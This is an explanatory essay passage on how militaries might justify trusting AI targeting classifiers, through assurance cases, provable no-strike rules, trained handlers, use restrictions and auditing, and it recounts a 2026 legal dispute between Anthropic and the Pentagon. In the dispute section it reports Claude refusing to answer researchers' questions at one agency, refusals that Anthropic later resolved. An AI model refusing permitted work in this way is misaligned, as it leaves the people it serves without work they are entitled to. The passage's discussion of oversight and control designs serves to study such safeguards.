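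An assurance case also cannot address doubts that nobody raised, and people who want approval have little reason to look for them. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, an older kind of assurance case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

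### A provable rule around the classifier

Consider again the rule that blocks any recommendation within 500 metres of a site on the no-strike list. The program measures the distance from the recommended point r to every listed site s, and passes the recommendation on to the commander only if each distance is at least 500 metres. The proof is almost as short as the program. Since the program compares r with every s, any recommendation that gets through satisfies

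|r − s| ≥ 500 for every s on the list.

The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so engineers can replace the model every month without repeating the proof. Neither a statistical bound nor an assurance case has this advantage.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general version of this design in 2001. A complex component normally runs the system, and a simple, verified one takes over when the complex one is about to leave the safe range. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a comparable system, although it overrides a human pilot instead of a learned model. It compares the aircraft's path with a digital terrain map and pulls the aircraft up when a crash is imminent.

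The proof for the no-strike rule covers the coordinates on the list, not the hospitals themselves. Suppose the recorded position of a hospital can be up to 300 metres out, and the target's position up to 20 metres. A recommendation exactly 500 metres from the recorded point could then be only

500 − 300 − 20 = 180 metres

from the real hospital. Engineers can correct for errors of known size by increasing the radius to 820 metres, which guarantees a true distance of 500. But the blocked area around each site becomes 2.7 times as large, so the rule also blocks more lawful targets.

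A larger radius doesn't protect a hospital that is missing from the list. If the list contains 97 of a province's 100 hospitals, the rule doesn't protect the other three, even though the proof is still valid. The rule would have protected the school in Minab only if somebody had listed it.

An enemy who learns the radius can park his launchers 400 metres from a listed clinic. The commander may then need a way to override the rule, and the proof does not cover how she uses the override. The rule also does not help her decide whether a truck two kilometres from the nearest listed site is military.

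### People who know the system's habits

Wood's earlier work compared opaque weapons with explosives dogs, whose handlers learn when to trust them. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) turns the comparison into a proposal for training soldiers. He argues that people who work with an opaque and partly unpredictable system should think of themselves as its handlers, not its users. He points out that trust in an animal depends more on familiarity than on technical knowledge. Owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist understands animal behavior better.

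The handler would join while engineers were still training the system. She would learn what data they used, watch the system make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, she would decide whether conditions were suitable for using it, and she would be responsible for the outcome. After a mission, she would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. A handler who had often seen the classifier fail at dusk would know to distrust it then, even if the problem was not in any test report.

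Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A dog's mistake affects one place, while a networked AI system can repeat the same mistake on many platforms at once. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. He cites a soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. Wood calls the proposal a sketch and supports it with arguments rather than an experiment.

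Models may also change faster than handlers can get to know them. Kane and Chaudhry contrast the Pentagon's older AI systems, which did one task and stayed fixed, with generative models, which "change constantly". If a handler reviews 20 outputs a day and a new version arrives every 30 days, she sees 600 outputs from each version. A fault that occurs once in 200 outputs will appear about three times, which may be just enough for her to recognise it, but one that occurs once in 5,000 has only an 11 per cent chance of appearing. Some behaviours probably carry over from one version to the next, but she cannot tell which without testing.

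An army could keep one version for a year, though it would then be using an older model. It would still have little access to a commercial language model's training, because the vendor does most of it before any soldier sees the product. A handler could at best attend the later fine-tuning, when engineers adapt the model to military work.

Familiarity also needs feedback to justify relying on a system. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that experts develop reliable intuitions only when their surroundings are regular enough to learn and they find out whether they were right. A dog handler soon learns whether there was a bomb, but an analyst often never learns who was in the truck. Her confidence in the classifier may therefore grow without her judgement improving.

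Stadelmann and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that they call co-learning labs. A team would practise missions with its AI system at a training ground where the testers already know the right answers, while cameras, radios and trackers record what happens. Engineers would use the recordings to fine-tune the system for that team, and auditors could study them too. Stadelmann and colleagues say that some of this is speculative. Each team would also have a different version of the system, which testers would have to measure separately.

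### Restrictions on use

An army can also leave the software unchanged and restrict how people use its output, for example by requiring independent confirmation before a strike. In the earlier example of a region with few fighters, an independent second source raised the share of correct flags from 8 to 45 per cent. But an analyst who confirmed the Minab target by consulting the main intelligence database would have repeated the database's mistake.

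A minimum review time is simpler to impose. At 20 seconds a target, the pace that Abraham's sources described in Gaza, one analyst can approve 1,000 targets in less than six hours. At ten minutes each, the same targets would take 167 hours, or a 12-hour shift for each of 14 analysts. The rule limits how many strikes an army can approve in a day, which may prevent more harm than the extra attention to each target. But an analyst can still open a file, wait ten minutes and approve it unread. Stadelmann and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people without a real say in a decision become bored and start to approve mechanically.

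The strictest restriction is to bar software from a task altogether. This requires no estimate of the error rate, but it gives up any benefit if the software would have made fewer mistakes than people. Its effect also depends on how the rule defines the task. A ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human approval, does not apply to a system if a person approves its targets, even if that approval takes only 20 seconds.

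### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and its customer, the Pentagon, went to court after disagreeing about which uses of Claude to exclude. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. These limits did not cover decision support, and Central Command reportedly used Claude to rank targets in Iran.

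Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's limit on weapons in a public statement in February, saying that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule out such weapons for the future.

The Pentagon holds that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its product may support. In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to keep the company's products out of its contracts. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate the company's terms of use.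 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a broader reason that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, gave on CNBC on 20 November. He said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, and that most of the department's suppliers develop weapons and need to do such work. His list is longer than the two uses that MeriTalk reports.

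Anthropic and the Pentagon both argue that the model is unreliable. Anthropic thinks it is too likely to make mistakes if nobody checks its targets, while the Pentagon thinks it is too likely to refuse an order. Both worries are reasonable, and measuring the failure rate would help assess each. A tester could give the model 300 lawful requests and count the refusals, although the result would not settle who should decide what the model may do.

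Two courts reached opposite results under the two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the second law covers risks from "any person", not only from an adversary. The majority also found that Anthropic was designated because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

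Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government urged the court on 18 November to decline, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

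A restriction set by a vendor lasts only as long as the customer keeps buying from that vendor. Removing Claude does not stop the Pentagon from using another model in an autonomous weapon, because it has other cleared vendors. A law or a military directive would apply to every vendor's product.

### What an outside reviewer could check

Suppose an auditor who has a security clearance but no part in the programme wants to know whether the army has good grounds for using the classifier.

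| Ground | What she could check | What she would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance case | Whether each claim has evidence, and whether a fresh sample gives the same result | That nobody has overlooked an important doubt |
| Provable rule | The code and its proof, and the record of overrides | That the no-strike list is complete and accurate |
| Experienced handlers | Training records, and how well handlers predict mistakes | That what they learned applies to the current version and the present war |
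| Restrictions on use | Time stamps, approvals, sources consulted and contract terms | That people read the files and that the sources were really independent |

She could check the rule most thoroughly, but its guarantee is the narrowest. If she compared a random sample of 100 hospitals on the list with recent satellite images and found each one at its listed location, she could be fairly confident that few entries were wrong. To find hospitals missing from the list, she would have to start from the images or from a health ministry's records.

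The auditor can test a handler's intuition, although it seems the hardest ground to check. If the classifier misclassifies 10 of 100 images, the auditor can ask the handler to pick the ten results that seem least trustworthy. Guessing would find one mistake on average, so a handler who finds seven clearly knows something about the system. The auditor could repeat the test in an afternoon for each new version, if she had new images with reliable labels.

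The assurance case is the broadest of the four because it can include the other three as evidence. For the truck at the edge of the village, it could include the proof of the no-strike rule, the handler's test results and the log of review times. The auditor could then see which claims are supported by a proof, which by a sample and which by somebody's judgement.

A reviewer without a security clearance could check very little of this. She could read the framework by Kapusta and colleagues, but probably not the case for any particular targeting tool. Even Claude's refusals at one agency became public only when the government needed them as evidence in court.
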